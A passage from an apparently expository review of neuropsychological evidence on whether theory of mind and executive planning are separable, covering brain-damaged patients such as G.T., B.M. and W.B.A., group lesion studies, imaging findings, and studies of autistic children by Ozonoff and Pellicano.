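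The Hayling test does leave more to the participant. In its second part, the tester reads out a sentence with the last word missing, and the participant has to complete it with a word that makes no sense there. G.T. found this so hard that the testers stopped after four sentences. Both this task and the Stroop test require inhibition, but Bird and colleagues point out that the correct answer in the Stroop test is printed on the page, while in the Hayling test people have to come up with one. They think G.T. probably couldn't devise a strategy for finding unrelated words. They also allow that her stroke may have made it harder to produce words without a prompt, since she spoke little in conversation.

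Bird and colleagues gave her five tests of theory of mind. She correctly ordered three picture stories about people's thoughts and three that required no understanding of thoughts. She then heard a selection of the Strange Stories involving double bluffs, mistakes, persuasion and white lies, and scored 16 out of 16. She also got full marks on the physical stories. The tester turned each story over before she answered, so she had to rely on her poor memory. Two raters who knew nothing about the study scored her answers and agreed on every one.

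G.T. did less well at predicting embarrassment. In 14 short stories, someone broke a social rule by accident. G.T. thought the person would be embarrassed in only 10 of them, while 12 controls averaged 13.3, a significant difference. In one story, Sandra takes a full trolley to a checkout for ten items or fewer without noticing, and the cashier points to the sign. G.T. argued that Sandra had no reason to be embarrassed because she had made an honest mistake. G.T. had correctly worked out what Sandra did and didn't know, so her difficulty seems to have been with how people feel about their mistakes.

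The faux pas results fit this interpretation. G.T. missed two of the ten blunders, but she never reported one in the ten stories that had none. She sometimes denied that anyone had said something they shouldn't have, explaining that the speaker didn't know the full situation, but then agreed that the remark was tactless or hurtful. She also got 12% of the factual questions wrong, compared with 1% for the controls, so forgetting or misunderstanding parts of the stories may have lowered her score.

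### Weaknesses in G.T.'s case

The fifth test of theory of mind adds almost no evidence. G.T. watched animations in which two triangles appeared to bluff, mock, persuade or surprise each other, and chose the best of four descriptions for each. She got two out of four right, and eight controls averaged three. By Crawford's test, only a score of one or zero would have been significantly low, and guessing would give an average score of one. Bird and colleagues accept that the test could easily miss a subtle problem.

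Full marks on the Strange Stories are better evidence, but they can't rule out a mild loss. B.M. failed seven of the 24 stories in the full set, so the test can reveal a serious loss. But G.T. was probably unusually able before her stroke, judging by a reading test used to estimate earlier intelligence, so she could have lost a little ability and still done well. Even so, a mild loss would be very different from her result on Six Elements.

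Her memory is a bigger worry. When asked to recall a short story after a delay, G.T. did worse than 99% of people. She might have spent eight minutes naming pictures because she forgot she had other tasks. Bird and colleagues describe her problem as one of planning and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). If forgetting explains the whole result, her case would show that theory of mind can survive a loss of memory, but not that it can survive a loss of planning.

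Forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation. It can't easily explain her result on the Hayling test, where there is nothing to remember from one sentence to the next. She also performed normally on card sorting, which requires people to keep the current rule in mind. Her occupational therapists noticed that she didn't seem to approach problems systematically. These observations suggest that she had trouble organising her own behaviour, and that her poor memory made it worse.

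### The two patients side by side

B.M. and G.T. both took Six Elements, Zoo Map and Rule Shift, and both heard versions of the Strange Stories. The healthy average for Six Elements in this table comes from norms cited in *Cognitive functioning after medial frontal lobe damage including the anterior cingulate cortex* (Baird, Dewar and colleagues, 2006). The other healthy averages come from Fine and colleagues.

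| Test | B.M. | G.T. | Healthy mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Elements (planning) | 4/4 | 1/4 | 3.52 (0.80) |
| Zoo Map (planning) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.4 (2.0) |
| Rule Shift (changing rules) | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3.4 (0.9) |
| Strange Stories (theory of mind) | 17/24 | 16/16 | 22.6 (1.7) out of 24 |

B.M. did better on both planning tests, while G.T. did better on the stories and slightly better at changing rules. G.T. lacked the ability to manage an open-ended task, but her executive function wasn't worse than B.M.'s in every respect.

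G.T. also did poorly on the Zoo Map test, but so do many healthy people, and her score was only 0.7 standard deviations below the mean. The printed standard deviation of 2.0 may be a mistake, because with a mean of 2.4 and a maximum score of 4, it would require almost everyone to score either 0 or 4. But even if the true figure were half as large, her score would be only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, which isn't low enough to count as abnormal. On Six Elements, by contrast, she scored more than three standard deviations below the mean.

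The evidence that G.T. couldn't plan therefore comes mainly from one formal test, Six Elements, supported by the Hayling test and by what her husband and therapists saw. Six Elements requires little looking ahead, and Bird and colleagues didn't give her the Tower of London, which requires more. G.T. might have been able to solve a seven-move puzzle in front of her. Her case is strong evidence about managing several tasks without prompts, but much weaker evidence about working out a sequence of moves in advance.

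The pair does meet Shallice's requirement that the scores cross over. If a single resource supported both abilities, G.T.'s perfect score on the stories would suggest that she had more of it than B.M., and she should have done at least as well as he did on Six Elements, but she did worse. She heard fewer stories than he did, and he might have been able to explain those too, but he failed so many other tests of theory of mind that this seems unlikely to change the result. Their injuries were also in different parts of the brain, which on Davies's reasoning makes separate systems a better explanation.

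B.M.'s case counts against any theory that false-belief tests and executive tests use exactly the same ability, including Frye's idea that both depend on nested rules. G.T.'s case counts much less against Russell's later account, which is about holding and shifting arbitrary rules, because she could still do that and because she had her stroke in her sixties, long after she had acquired a theory of mind.

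### Other patients who understand minds but have executive problems

J.S., an electrical engineer in his fifties who had a head injury, is a better case against Russell's account (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000, *Impaired social response reversal*). He had been quiet, but after the injury he became violent and showed no remorse. He completed only three categories in a card-sorting test before the testers stopped because he was so frustrated. In the Hayling test, he had to end a sentence about a captain with an unrelated word, but he couldn't stop himself from saying "ship". He estimated that a pint of milk weighed ten pounds, then seven. But he got all 24 of the Strange Stories right.

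J.S. and B.M. took the same 24 stories and the same modified version of the card-sorting test, so we can compare them more directly than B.M. and G.T. J.S. scored 24 on the stories to B.M.'s 17, but did much worse on card sorting and the Hayling test. This is a clear crossover between theory of mind and two executive functions, inhibition and changing rules. It doesn't show a crossover with planning, because Blair and Cipolotti report no formal planning test. They do mention that J.S. often left the hospital to wander around London with no clear goal or idea of when he would stop. That sounds like poor planning, but it could also be impulsiveness or boredom.

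J.S.'s case also makes it easier to interpret G.T.'s trouble with embarrassment. J.S. understood every bluff and lie in the Strange Stories, but he didn't attribute embarrassment to anyone in 20 stories where healthy people usually attribute it about 13 times. He also never attributed anger in ten stories designed to suggest it. Evidently a person can be very bad at predicting certain feelings and still be good at working out what someone believes or intends. G.T.'s problem of this kind was far milder, so it isn't a strong reason to doubt her understanding of beliefs.

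Blair and Cipolotti compared J.S. with another patient, C.L.A., who had severe executive problems but behaved normally towards other people. C.L.A. failed all seven executive tests they list for him, including the Stroop test, which J.S. passed. Like J.S., he scored 24 out of 24 on the stories but was not given a formal planning test. One of Fine and colleagues' healthy controls showed a similar pattern. This person did poorly on five executive tests, all of them measures of inhibition or changing rules, but had no difficulty with theory of mind.

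Bach, Happe and colleagues (2000), in *Theory of mind*, tested theory of mind and executive function in a 59-year-old man with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. His social behaviour was disturbed, and they expected him to do badly on both, but he understood the thoughts and feelings of people in stories and cartoons. They concluded that theory of mind doesn't depend on the executive skill of "overall strategy formation". That skill is closer to planning than card sorting is, though forming a strategy isn't necessarily the same as ordering steps toward a goal. Shaw and colleagues mistakenly list him with B.M. as someone with poor theory of mind and good executive function, when his theory of mind was good and his executive function was poor.

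In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described patients who couldn't organise a set of errands, a more natural test of planning. These patients are the best comparison for G.T.'s difficulties at home, and Bird and colleagues note that Burgess later found failures to switch tasks in people with damage to some of the same brain areas as G.T. The patients show that brain damage can make everyday planning very difficult, but the errands didn't test theory of mind, so the results don't show whether the patients still understood other people normally.

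### Other patients who might resemble B.M.

There are fewer convincing cases like B.M.'s. The closest is in Baird, Dewar and colleagues (2006), *Social and emotional functions in three patients with medial frontal lobe damage*, which reports results for all three patients on both theory of mind and Six Elements. Patient 2, a 39-year-old man with a brain tumour, had poor theory of mind but scored 3 out of 4 on Six Elements, which is within the normal range. The other two had normal theory of mind and normal Six Elements scores of 4 and 3.

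Patient 2 therefore resembles B.M. in planning, though only on one test. Unlike B.M., he failed the Hayling test and was very slow to think of words beginning with a given letter, so the two differ in executive function as a whole. Trouble with inhibition may have made the theory-of-mind tests harder for Patient 2. That explanation is much less plausible for B.M., given his sixteen normal scores.

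Patient 2's poor theory of mind is also hard to reconcile with G.T.'s case. Baird and colleagues suggest that he had trouble because his tumour affected both sides of the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the medial frontal lobes, but G.T. had damage to that area on both sides and passed nearly every test. His tumour had also spread outside the frontal lobes, including into part of the temporal lobes, which may explain the difference. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication*, a later review, counts G.T.'s case among several reports of patients with damage confined to the medial prefrontal cortex who had no trouble with theory of mind, so her case may not be an isolated exception.

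More patients like B.M. may be found among people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. Adenzato and colleagues (2009) suggest that a specific problem with theory of mind partly explains the changes in behaviour that many of these patients develop. They base this partly on work by Sinclair Lough and colleagues, who described a patient with the disease in 2001. A patient with a specific loss of theory of mind would match B.M. only if they also did well on planning tests, which the hypothesis doesn't establish. The timing of the tests would matter too, because a patient who can plan early on may lose that ability as the disease spreads.

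## What do groups of patients show?

Most groups of patients with frontal damage do badly on both theory-of-mind and executive tests. This is compatible with the cases of B.M. and G.T., because a group's average can hide people like them. Suppose the two abilities depend on separate but neighbouring brain regions, and injuries often spread across both. Of 20 patients, 12 might have damage to both regions, four to the first only and four to the second only. If patients score 10 on a test when the relevant region is intact and 5 when it isn't, the group will average 6 on each test. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the abilities fail together, although eight of the 20 patients have one ability intact.

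The tests themselves can also create a link between theory of mind and executive function, because a patient with a poor memory or weak inhibition might fail a false-belief task without having lost any understanding of beliefs. Some researchers therefore adjust for executive scores, and others design theory-of-mind tests that demand less memory and inhibition.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

*The frontal lobes are necessary for 'theory of mind'* (Stuss, Gallup and Alexander, 2001) reviewed earlier work on frontal patients and found only one controlled experiment on theory of mind, published by Valerie Stone and colleagues in 1998. That experiment included nobody with damage to the right frontal lobe alone and nobody with damage elsewhere in the brain, so it couldn't show whether frontal damage in particular caused the patients' difficulties. *Seeing it my way* (Samson, Apperly and colleagues,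 2005) reports that some of these patients reasoned better about mental states when they had aids that reduced the load on working memory, so part of their difficulty was probably in keeping track of the story.

*'Theory of mind' impairments and their relationship to executive functioning* (Rowe et al., 2001) compared 31 patients who had lost part of one frontal lobe in surgery, 15 on the right and 16 on the left, with 31 matched controls. The participants listened to stories in which a character acted on a false belief. Both groups of patients did worse than the controls on first- and second-order beliefs. Both also had a range of executive problems, but these seemed to be independent of their theory of mind problems.

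Damage to separate, neighbouring systems could make patients do poorly on both tests on average, even if those who score higher on one test don't tend to score higher on the other. The 20 invented patients show this pattern. But a study of 31 patients could easily miss a real link. If the true correlation between the two abilities were 0.3, fewer than four in ten studies of that size would find a statistically significant correlation.

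Stuss and colleagues tested 19 people with frontal brain damage, 13 with brain damage elsewhere and 14 healthy people on tasks that required little language or memory. An examiner hid a ball under one of five cups behind a curtain while two assistants sat nearby. In the easier version, one assistant wore clear glasses and the other wore opaque ones. In the harder version, one assistant sat beside the examiner and could see the cups, while the other sat beside the participant and couldn't. The examiner then opened the curtain, the assistants pointed to different cups, and the participant had to work out which assistant knew where the ball was.

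A third task tested whether participants could detect deception. The examiner hid a coin under one of two cups, and a single assistant always pointed to the empty one. Participants kept the coin if they chose the right cup. Otherwise, the assistant got it. No group had trouble with the glasses, but some patients made far more errors than the controls on the other two tasks.

| Site of damage | Patients | Impaired on the harder ball task | Impaired at detecting deception |
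|---|---|---|---|
| Right frontal lobe | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Left frontal lobe | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Both frontal lobes | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Right side, outside the frontal lobe | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Left side, outside the frontal lobe | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The paper's title claims more than these results support. Eleven of the 19 frontal patients did the harder ball task normally, and the difference between frontal patients, other patients and controls narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Five of the 19 frontal patients were impaired at detecting deception (26%), but so were four of the 13 other patients (31%). More strikingly, all five impaired frontal patients had damage to both frontal lobes. Errors were most closely related to damage on the inner surface of the right frontal lobe.

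G.T. had extensive damage to the inner surfaces on both sides, yet she explained every double bluff she heard. The coin task may instead be difficult because participants have to go against an assistant who keeps pointing at a cup. A patient with weak inhibition might follow the pointing hand even after realising that it misleads. Another participant might win every coin by learning to pick the other cup, without thinking about the assistant's motives.

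Researchers also disagree about which side of the brain matters more. Griffin and colleagues (2006) cite a 1999 study in which Happé and colleagues gave cartoons and short stories to people with damage to one hemisphere. People with damage on the right had particular trouble understanding mental states, unlike those with damage on the left. But Shaw and colleagues cite research on brain damage that found the opposite.

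### Damage to the amygdala

Shaw and colleagues' own study provides a better comparison, because they also tested 14 patients whose lesions had spared the amygdala. The theory-of-mind scores below are percentages averaged over several tests. In the Brixton test, patients must spot a rule and notice when it changes.

| Group | Theory of mind | Hayling | Brixton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early amygdala damage | 81.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
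| Adult amygdala damage | 89.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Lesions elsewhere | 90.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Healthy people | 95.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The patients with early damage did about as well as the other patients on the two executive tests, so weak inhibition or difficulty with rules can't easily explain their poorer theory of mind. This is probably the best group evidence that theory of mind can be worse when executive function isn't, although neither test involves planning.

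All three groups of patients did worse than healthy people on both theory of mind tests and the Hayling test. Epilepsy, or the drugs for it, may have impaired many of their abilities. If so, the two deficits would appear together in a group even if they were otherwise unrelated.

The paper's abstract says that people who lost a healthy amygdala as adults had unimpaired theory of mind compared with healthy people, but in the results their overall score is significantly lower. Patients with an intact amygdala scored about the same, so losing the amygdala probably didn't cause the lower score.

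### Dementia and Parkinson's disease

Lough, Kipps and colleagues (2006), in *Social reasoning, emotion and empathy in frontotemporal dementia*, asked 18 patients and 13 healthy controls to explain why cartoons were funny. The patients explained an average of 2.4 out of ten jokes about mental states, and the controls explained 6.4. On jokes about physical events, the averages were much closer, at 8.1 and 9.2.

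The patients also did worse on the Hayling and Brixton tests of executive function, and those with lower scores explained fewer cartoons of both kinds. Executive problems therefore seem to have made cartoons harder to understand in general. After Lough and colleagues adjusted for Hayling scores, the patients were still worse than controls on mental-state jokes but no worse on physical ones. The adjustment removes only what the Hayling test measures, and no single test measures executive function perfectly. But to explain the result, any remaining executive weakness would have to affect jokes about minds much more than jokes about objects.

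A selection of the Strange Stories gave a different result. The patients were further behind controls on stories about physical events (4.5 out of 8, against 7.0) than on stories about mental states (3.3 against 4.8). Their understanding of the stories correlated strongly with both executive tests (0.67 for Hayling and 0.81 for Brixton). Lough and colleagues suggest that stories require more working memory than cartoons do. The stories alone would not have provided good evidence of a specific problem with theory of mind.

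In Parkinson's disease, the two deficits seem to go together more closely. *Parkinsonian Patients with Deficits in the Dysexecutive Spectrum* (Costa, Peppe and colleagues, 2013) compared 15 patients with poor executive function, 15 patients with normal executive function and 30 healthy people. None of the patients had dementia. Those with poor executive function did worse than both other groups on every faux pas question. The patients with normal executive function did as well as the healthy people.

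We would expect this if adults need executive function to recognise a faux pas. But patients with executive problems may also have more widespread brain changes, which could impair theory of mind separately. The study found no sign of a group like B.M., with good executive function and poor theory of mind, though a normal average doesn't rule out a few such patients.

### How consistent the results are

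Aboulafia-Brakha and colleagues (2011), in *Theory of mind tasks and executive functions*, reviewed 24 group studies of people with acquired neurological disorders. They describe theory of mind and executive function as "tightly associated", but they also found a few cases in which one was impaired without the other, and concluded that a single function can't explain both. They couldn't link theory of mind with any specific executive process. They considered only memory updating, shifting, inhibition and access to stored information, so their conclusion doesn't cover planning.

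They also found that first-order false-belief tasks and Happé's stories seem less sensitive to brain damage than other tests of theory of mind. This somewhat weakens the cases of G.T. and J.S., because their full marks on those stories are the best evidence that they understood other people.

Results are even more mixed in people with severe brain injuries. *Theory of Mind after Severe Acquired Brain Injury* (Bivona, Formisano and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers on these patients. Some researchers found that patients with poor working memory or inhibition also did poorly on theory of mind, and others found no such link. In one study that did measure planning, Havet-Thomassin and colleagues gave patients and healthy people the Tower of London, three other executive tests and two tests of theory of mind. They found no significant correlation between the executive tests and the theory of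 mind tests.

This is more relevant to planning than most of the group research, but one of the theory-of-mind tests was Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Lough and colleagues regard it as a test of recognising complex emotions rather than purely mental states. Someone could be good at recognising emotions and still struggle to work out another person's false beliefs.

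Bivona and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Turkstra and colleagues varied how much people had to hold in mind during a video test of theory of mind. This load was related to performance in both injured and healthy people, but poor working memory couldn't fully account for the injured group's lower scores.

### When patients don't know the right answer

Ian Apperly, Dana Samson and colleagues reduced the demands of the false-belief task further by using silent videos. A woman sees a man put a green object in one of two boxes, but viewers can't see which. She leaves the room, the man swaps the boxes, and she comes back and points to one of them. She is wrong about where the object is, so viewers should choose the other box. They don't know where the object is until they realise she is mistaken, so they don't have to suppress their own knowledge of the right answer. Other videos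 make similar demands on memory or inhibition but don't require viewers to think about her beliefs.

Some patients with frontal damage also made mistakes on the control videos, so their errors about beliefs didn't necessarily reflect a problem with theory of mind. But three patients with damage around the left temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, had trouble specifically with reasoning about beliefs.

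Samson and colleagues then studied W.B.A., who had a stroke at 56 that damaged his right frontal and temporal lobes. When they tested his theory of mind, he was back at work and living independently, but his inhibition was still poor. He got 11 of the 12 false-belief videos right. In a second set, W.B.A. saw the man move the object while the woman was away and had to say which box she would open first. He got only one of 12 right, although he answered all 12 memory control questions correctly.

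Someone guessing between two boxes would get about six right, and would get one or none only about three times in a thousand. W.B.A. kept predicting that the woman would look where the object really was, so he wasn't guessing. He saw the right answer after every video and noticed that he always failed when she was out of the room during the move, but he couldn't work out why.

W.B.A. could therefore work out that someone had a false belief, but only when he didn't already know the truth. He had the same problem with other kinds of perspective. When he had to choose a picture showing how four coloured circles looked from someone else's seat at the table, he usually chose his own view. He was also asked how other people, including a supporter of the rival team and someone who didn't care who won, would feel during an imaginary football match involving his favourite team. Most of his mistakes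 matched his own feelings.

The three patients with left temporo-parietal damage failed the easier false-belief videos, which W.B.A. passed, but they had less trouble than he did choosing between competing stimuli. Their problem therefore can't just have been a worse case of his. Samson and colleagues conclude that working out someone else's perspective and setting aside one's own are separate processes that depend on different parts of the brain.

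In a group study using ordinary false-belief stories, W.B.A. would probably count as having poor theory of mind and poor executive function. Rowe and colleagues' patients may have included people like him. His case supports the view that adults sometimes need inhibition to use their theory of mind, but it doesn't show that losing inhibition removes their understanding of belief.

A general problem with inhibition doesn't always have this effect. W.B.A. did poorly on the Hayling test, but so did G.T. and J.S., who both explained other people's beliefs well. A patient's own knowledge can't explain every failure either. In Stuss and colleagues' harder ball task, the participants didn't know where the ball was, yet eight of the 19 frontal patients still made too many errors.

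### The role of general intelligence

Frontal damage also tends to lower fluid intelligence, which could affect scores on almost any of these tests. Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, found that frontal patients did no worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of adapting to rule changes. A poor card-sorting score may therefore reflect a general loss of reasoning ability rather than a specific problem with switching rules, and the same general loss could explain any link between card sorting and theory of mind.

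Fluid intelligence didn't fully explain the patients' difficulties with faux pas stories, proverbs or the Hotel task. Poor performance on these tests seemed to be associated with damage to the front of the right frontal lobe. In the Hotel task, as in Six Elements, participants have to divide a limited time between several simple jobs, so it is closer to everyday planning than card sorting is.

Roca and colleagues found that patients still had difficulty with a test of theory of mind and a test of planning after accounting for fluid intelligence, and the same part of the brain may be involved in both. This is among the harder group evidence to reconcile with the view that the two abilities are completely separate. The tests might share a process or depend on separate processes that are close together in the brain. G.T.'s results make the second explanation more plausible, since she did very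 badly on Six Elements but her faux pas score was within the normal range.

### Brain activity during belief and executive tasks

Brain imaging avoids the problem of lesions that spread, because researchers can compare activity during different tasks in the same healthy people. Koster-Hale and Saxe describe how 63 people read stories about false beliefs and stories about false photographs. A photograph becomes "false" when the scene changes after someone takes it. Both kinds of story require readers to separate an outdated representation from reality, but only the belief stories involve a mind. The belief stories produced more activity around the temporo-parietal junction on both sides, in the medial prefrontal cortex and in several other regions.

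Saxe, Schulz and Jiang (2006) compared belief reasoning with executive control more directly in *Reading minds versus following rules*. They asked whether false-belief tasks measure only executive skills, whether executive control matters only while children are acquiring a theory of mind, or whether adults use both it and something specific to theory of mind.

The scans favoured the last of these. Non-overlapping regions responded selectively to choosing a response and to attributing beliefs, which would be surprising if belief tasks measured only executive skills. The belief tasks also engaged the regions involved in choosing a response, so adults seem to use executive control in these tasks. This fits the case of W.B.A., who could work out that someone else held a false belief but couldn't always avoid answering from his own knowledge.

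Choosing between responses is much simpler than planning a series of steps, so this experiment doesn't show whether planning and theory of mind use separate regions. And as Stuss and colleagues point out, a region can be active during a task without being needed for it. G.T., for example, still had a good theory of mind after losing much of her medial prefrontal cortex.

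## Do autistic people have trouble with theory of mind, planning or both?

As a group, autistic people do worse than others on tests of both theory of mind and planning. But many individuals do well on one or both, and the best-known studies disagree about which difficulty is more common. Studying autistic children may also show whether someone can acquire one ability without the other, because they have their difficulties while they are still learning. Most of the patients with brain damage couldn't show this. G.T., for example, had known how to plan for decades before her stroke.

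### The claim of a selective deficit

The idea that autism specifically impairs theory of mind goes back to Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*. They gave the Sally and Anne test to autistic children, children with Down's syndrome and typically developing children. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Romero-Munguía, 2013) reports that 80% of the autistic children failed and 85% of the typically developing children passed. Low general ability doesn't easily explain this result, because the autistic children had the vocabulary of an average child of nearly five and a half, while the typically developing children were about four and a half. The children with Down's syndrome, despite their intellectual disability, also did better than the autistic children.

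In *The autistic child's theory of mind* (1989), Simon Baron-Cohen gave second-order tests to autistic children who had passed first-order tests. He reported that they were severely impaired on the second-order tests compared with children with Down's syndrome and typically developing children. He suggested that autism might involve a specific delay in acquiring a theory of mind.

The children might instead have failed because false-belief tests demand memory and inhibition. Debbie Zaitchik's test, described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, offers a way to check this by using a photograph instead of a belief. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Autistic children passed this test in two studies in the early 1990s, suggesting that executive demands couldn't explain their failures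 on false-belief tests. Pellicano (2007) points out in *Links Between Theory of Mind and Executive Function in Young Children With Autism* that later experiments challenged this conclusion.

In 1985, Baron-Cohen and colleagues found a theory-of-mind deficit in autistic children that general intelligence didn't explain. They didn't test planning, so their result left open whether autistic children could plan normally.

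### Executive problems in older children

In 1991, Ozonoff, Pennington and Rogers tested both abilities in autistic children and adolescents (average age 12), comparing each with a non-autistic participant of the same sex and similar age and verbal ability. The executive tests included the Tower of Hanoi and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. On these tests, 96% of the autistic participants scored below the comparison group's average, compared with 52% on first-order theory of mind and 87% on second-order theory of mind.

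Ozonoff and colleagues concluded that executive problems were the more basic feature of autism. They didn't think these problems caused the difficulties with theory of mind, because the two didn't always occur together. Pellicano objects to their definition of an impairment as a score below the comparison group's average. If scores follow a normal distribution, half of the comparison group will also fall below that average, so an impairment rate of 52% is about what we would expect from children with no difficulty.

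The executive result holds despite this objection. Of the autistic participants, 96% scored below the comparison average. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the autistic average was about 1.75 standard deviations below the comparison average. About 77% of the autistic participants would then still count as impaired under Pellicano's preferred cut-off of one standard deviation below the comparison average.

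The percentages also imply a pattern that Ozonoff and colleagues didn't report. On first-order theory of mind, 48% of the autistic participants did at least as well as the comparison average, but only 4% did so on the executive tests. At least 44% must therefore have matched or beaten the average on theory of mind while falling below it on executive function. Perner and Lang noticed that there should have been some children like this, who would support Perner's account but are ruled out by Russell's.

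The same team's companion study found this combination in a whole group. According to Romero-Munguía, the study compared autistic participants who still had the language abnormalities typical of autism with an Asperger group who didn't. The first group had an average verbal IQ of 76 and did worse than their controls on first- and second-order theory of mind. The Asperger group had an average verbal IQ of 92 and did about as well as their controls. Both groups did worse than controls on the Tower of Hanoi and card sorting.

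The Asperger group therefore resembled G.T., but they also had trouble with a puzzle that requires looking ahead, and nobody gave G.T. a puzzle like that. Most 12-year-olds, however, find false-belief stories easy and the Tower of Hanoi hard, so the Asperger group might have had a milder problem with theory of mind that the stories were too easy to reveal. When Happé gave her Strange Stories to autistic people who passed second-order tests, they still gave fewer correct explanations about mental states than controls did. In one story, a mother cooks her daughter's favourite meal, gets no thanks and says, "That's what I call politeness!" One autistic participant explained that the mother said this because she didn't want to disturb her daughter.

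### The opposite pattern in younger children

Pellicano tested 30 autistic children and 40 typically developing children aged four to seven. The groups had similar vocabulary and nonverbal ability. She gave them false-belief tests and four executive tests. She counted an autistic child as impaired if they scored more than one standard deviation below the typically developing average.

Her Tower of London had 16 problems, each taking one to four moves. In a hand game that tested inhibition, children had to point a finger when she made a fist and make a fist when she pointed. In a card task, they had to work out from feedback which cards were a teddy bear's favourites, then do the same for a new teddy with a different rule. The fourth test was a set of mazes, on which the autistic children did about as well as the others.

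This table shows how many autistic children had each combination of impairments, depending on the measure of executive function.

| Executive measure | Neither impaired | Both impaired | Only theory of mind impaired | Only executive function impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests combined | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Tower of London | 10 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Card task | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Hand game | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

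On the combined measure, all 12 children with an executive impairment also had poor theory of mind. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about four of the 12 to have normal theory of mind, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.15%.

Pellicano inferred that children need executive function to develop a theory of mind, as Russell claims. They may also need other things, such as language, so a child with good executive function could still have a poor theory of mind. Perner's account can't easily explain the eight children with poor theory of mind and normal executive function. Pellicano also mentions a less direct route, which Claire Hughes proposed. Children who can't control their behaviour may have fewer and worse interactions with other children, and so fewer chances to learn how other people think.

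A training study by Fisher and Happé gives this view weak support. Autistic children who practised executive skills did better on theory of mind two months later, but children who practised theory of mind didn't improve on executive tests. However, the executive training hadn't improved executive scores either, so it isn't clear why it would have helped with theory of mind.

The seven children who did normally on the Tower of London despite poor theory of mind come closer than B.M. to showing that a person can learn to plan without a normal theory of mind. B.M. passed the Sally and Anne test, so he might have had all the theory of mind that planning needs. The pattern in the children was the same when Pellicano left out second-order beliefs, so they had trouble with simpler tests than the ones B.M. struggled with. But they might still have had some understanding of belief, and they only had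 to plan up to four moves.

Planning was also less strongly linked to theory of mind than rule-switching was. The autistic children's theory-of-mind scores had a correlation of 0.47 with their scores on the Tower of London, a planning task, but this fell to 0.16 when Pellicano adjusted for age, verbal ability and nonverbal ability. After the same adjustment, their correlation with scores on the rule-switching card task was still 0.45. This fits Russell's later emphasis on holding and switching rules, but gives little reason to think that theory of mind depends on planning.

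The one-way split could also arise because the false-belief tests were harder. If both abilities draw on one resource and the false-belief tests needed more of it, nobody would fail only the executive tests. Pellicano considers this unlikely because other researchers had used the same tests successfully and scores on both sets varied to a similar extent. This evidence makes a large difference in difficulty less likely, but a one-way split can't rule it out.

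Verbal ability might be part of such a resource. The ten children with neither impairment had an average verbal IQ of 111, compared with 95 in each of the other two groups. But it can't be the whole explanation, because executive scores still helped predict theory of mind after Pellicano accounted for verbal IQ.

### Why the two teams disagree

Ozonoff's participants were about twice as old as Pellicano's, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. Pellicano suggests that autistic children could partly catch up in theory of mind as they grow, while their executive problems persist. Or the executive gap might widen because other children keep improving into adolescence. Some evidence suggests that executive problems appear gradually, as researchers have found them in autistic children of five and a half but not in four-year-olds.

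The idea that theory of mind catches up has less support. Ozonoff and McEvoy followed autistic adolescents without intellectual disability for three years and found that their theory of mind and planning were both seriously deficient and improved little. The adolescents might have partly caught up before the study began.

Test difficulty may matter as much as age. First-order tests distinguish well between children of the age Pellicano studied, but much less well between 12-year-olds. When Ozonoff and colleagues used harder, second-order tests, the proportion of autistic participants scoring below the comparison group's average rose from 52% to 87%, close to the 96% for executive function. Their claim that executive problems were much more common therefore depends heavily on the easier tests.

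The teams also studied different parts of the autism spectrum. Pellicano included only children with autistic disorder, leaving out ten with a less specific diagnosis on the spectrum. In the 1991 study, the clearest sign of good theory of mind with poor executive function came from the Asperger group. The teams' different results might reflect a real difference between the diagnoses, but they can't just be due to better language in the Asperger group. Pellicano's autistic children had a higher average verbal IQ (100) than that group, although the two teams measured it differently.

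Differences in age, task difficulty and diagnosis could together explain why the results conflict. If so, neither study is strong evidence about which ability children need first. A better study would follow the same children from about age four into adolescence, giving them harder tests of both abilities as they grow. It could show whether early executive function predicts later theory of mind, and whether early theory of mind predicts later executive function.

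### Could a theory-of-mind problem look like a planning problem?

Sarah White has proposed that autistic people do badly on executive tests because they don't realise what the experimenter wants. *A Review of Intentional and Cognitive Control in Autism* (Poljac and Bekkering, 2012) summarises her reasoning. The tests often have ambiguous instructions, so participants have to infer what the experimenter expects. Someone who finds it hard to take another person's perspective may get this wrong, even if they could easily do what the experimenter had in mind.

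In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the tester doesn't announce the sorting rule or say when it changes, and autistic people often keep using the old rule for too long. In more controlled experiments, participants know in advance when to switch, or are given a cue to respond to either a figure's colour or its shape. Most of these studies find little sign that autistic people have trouble switching.

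Poljac and Bekkering favour a different explanation, in which autistic people have trouble choosing what to do but can carry out a choice once they have made it. This also predicts worse results on open-ended tests. G.T. showed that pattern despite her good theory of mind, so people can evidently fail open-ended tests for reasons unrelated to understanding others.

B.M., who was diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome, is also a difficult case for White, because he did well on open-ended tests despite his poor theory of mind. But he passed first-order theory of mind tests, and that level of understanding may be enough to infer what a tester wants.

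If White is right that poor theory of mind makes children fail executive tests, Pellicano's results could mean the opposite of what she inferred. We would expect few children to fail only the executive tests, and she found none. The eight children who failed only the theory-of-mind tests might have found the executive instructions clear enough. Ozonoff's Asperger group fits White's proposal less well, because its members had executive problems but no measurable problem with theory of mind.

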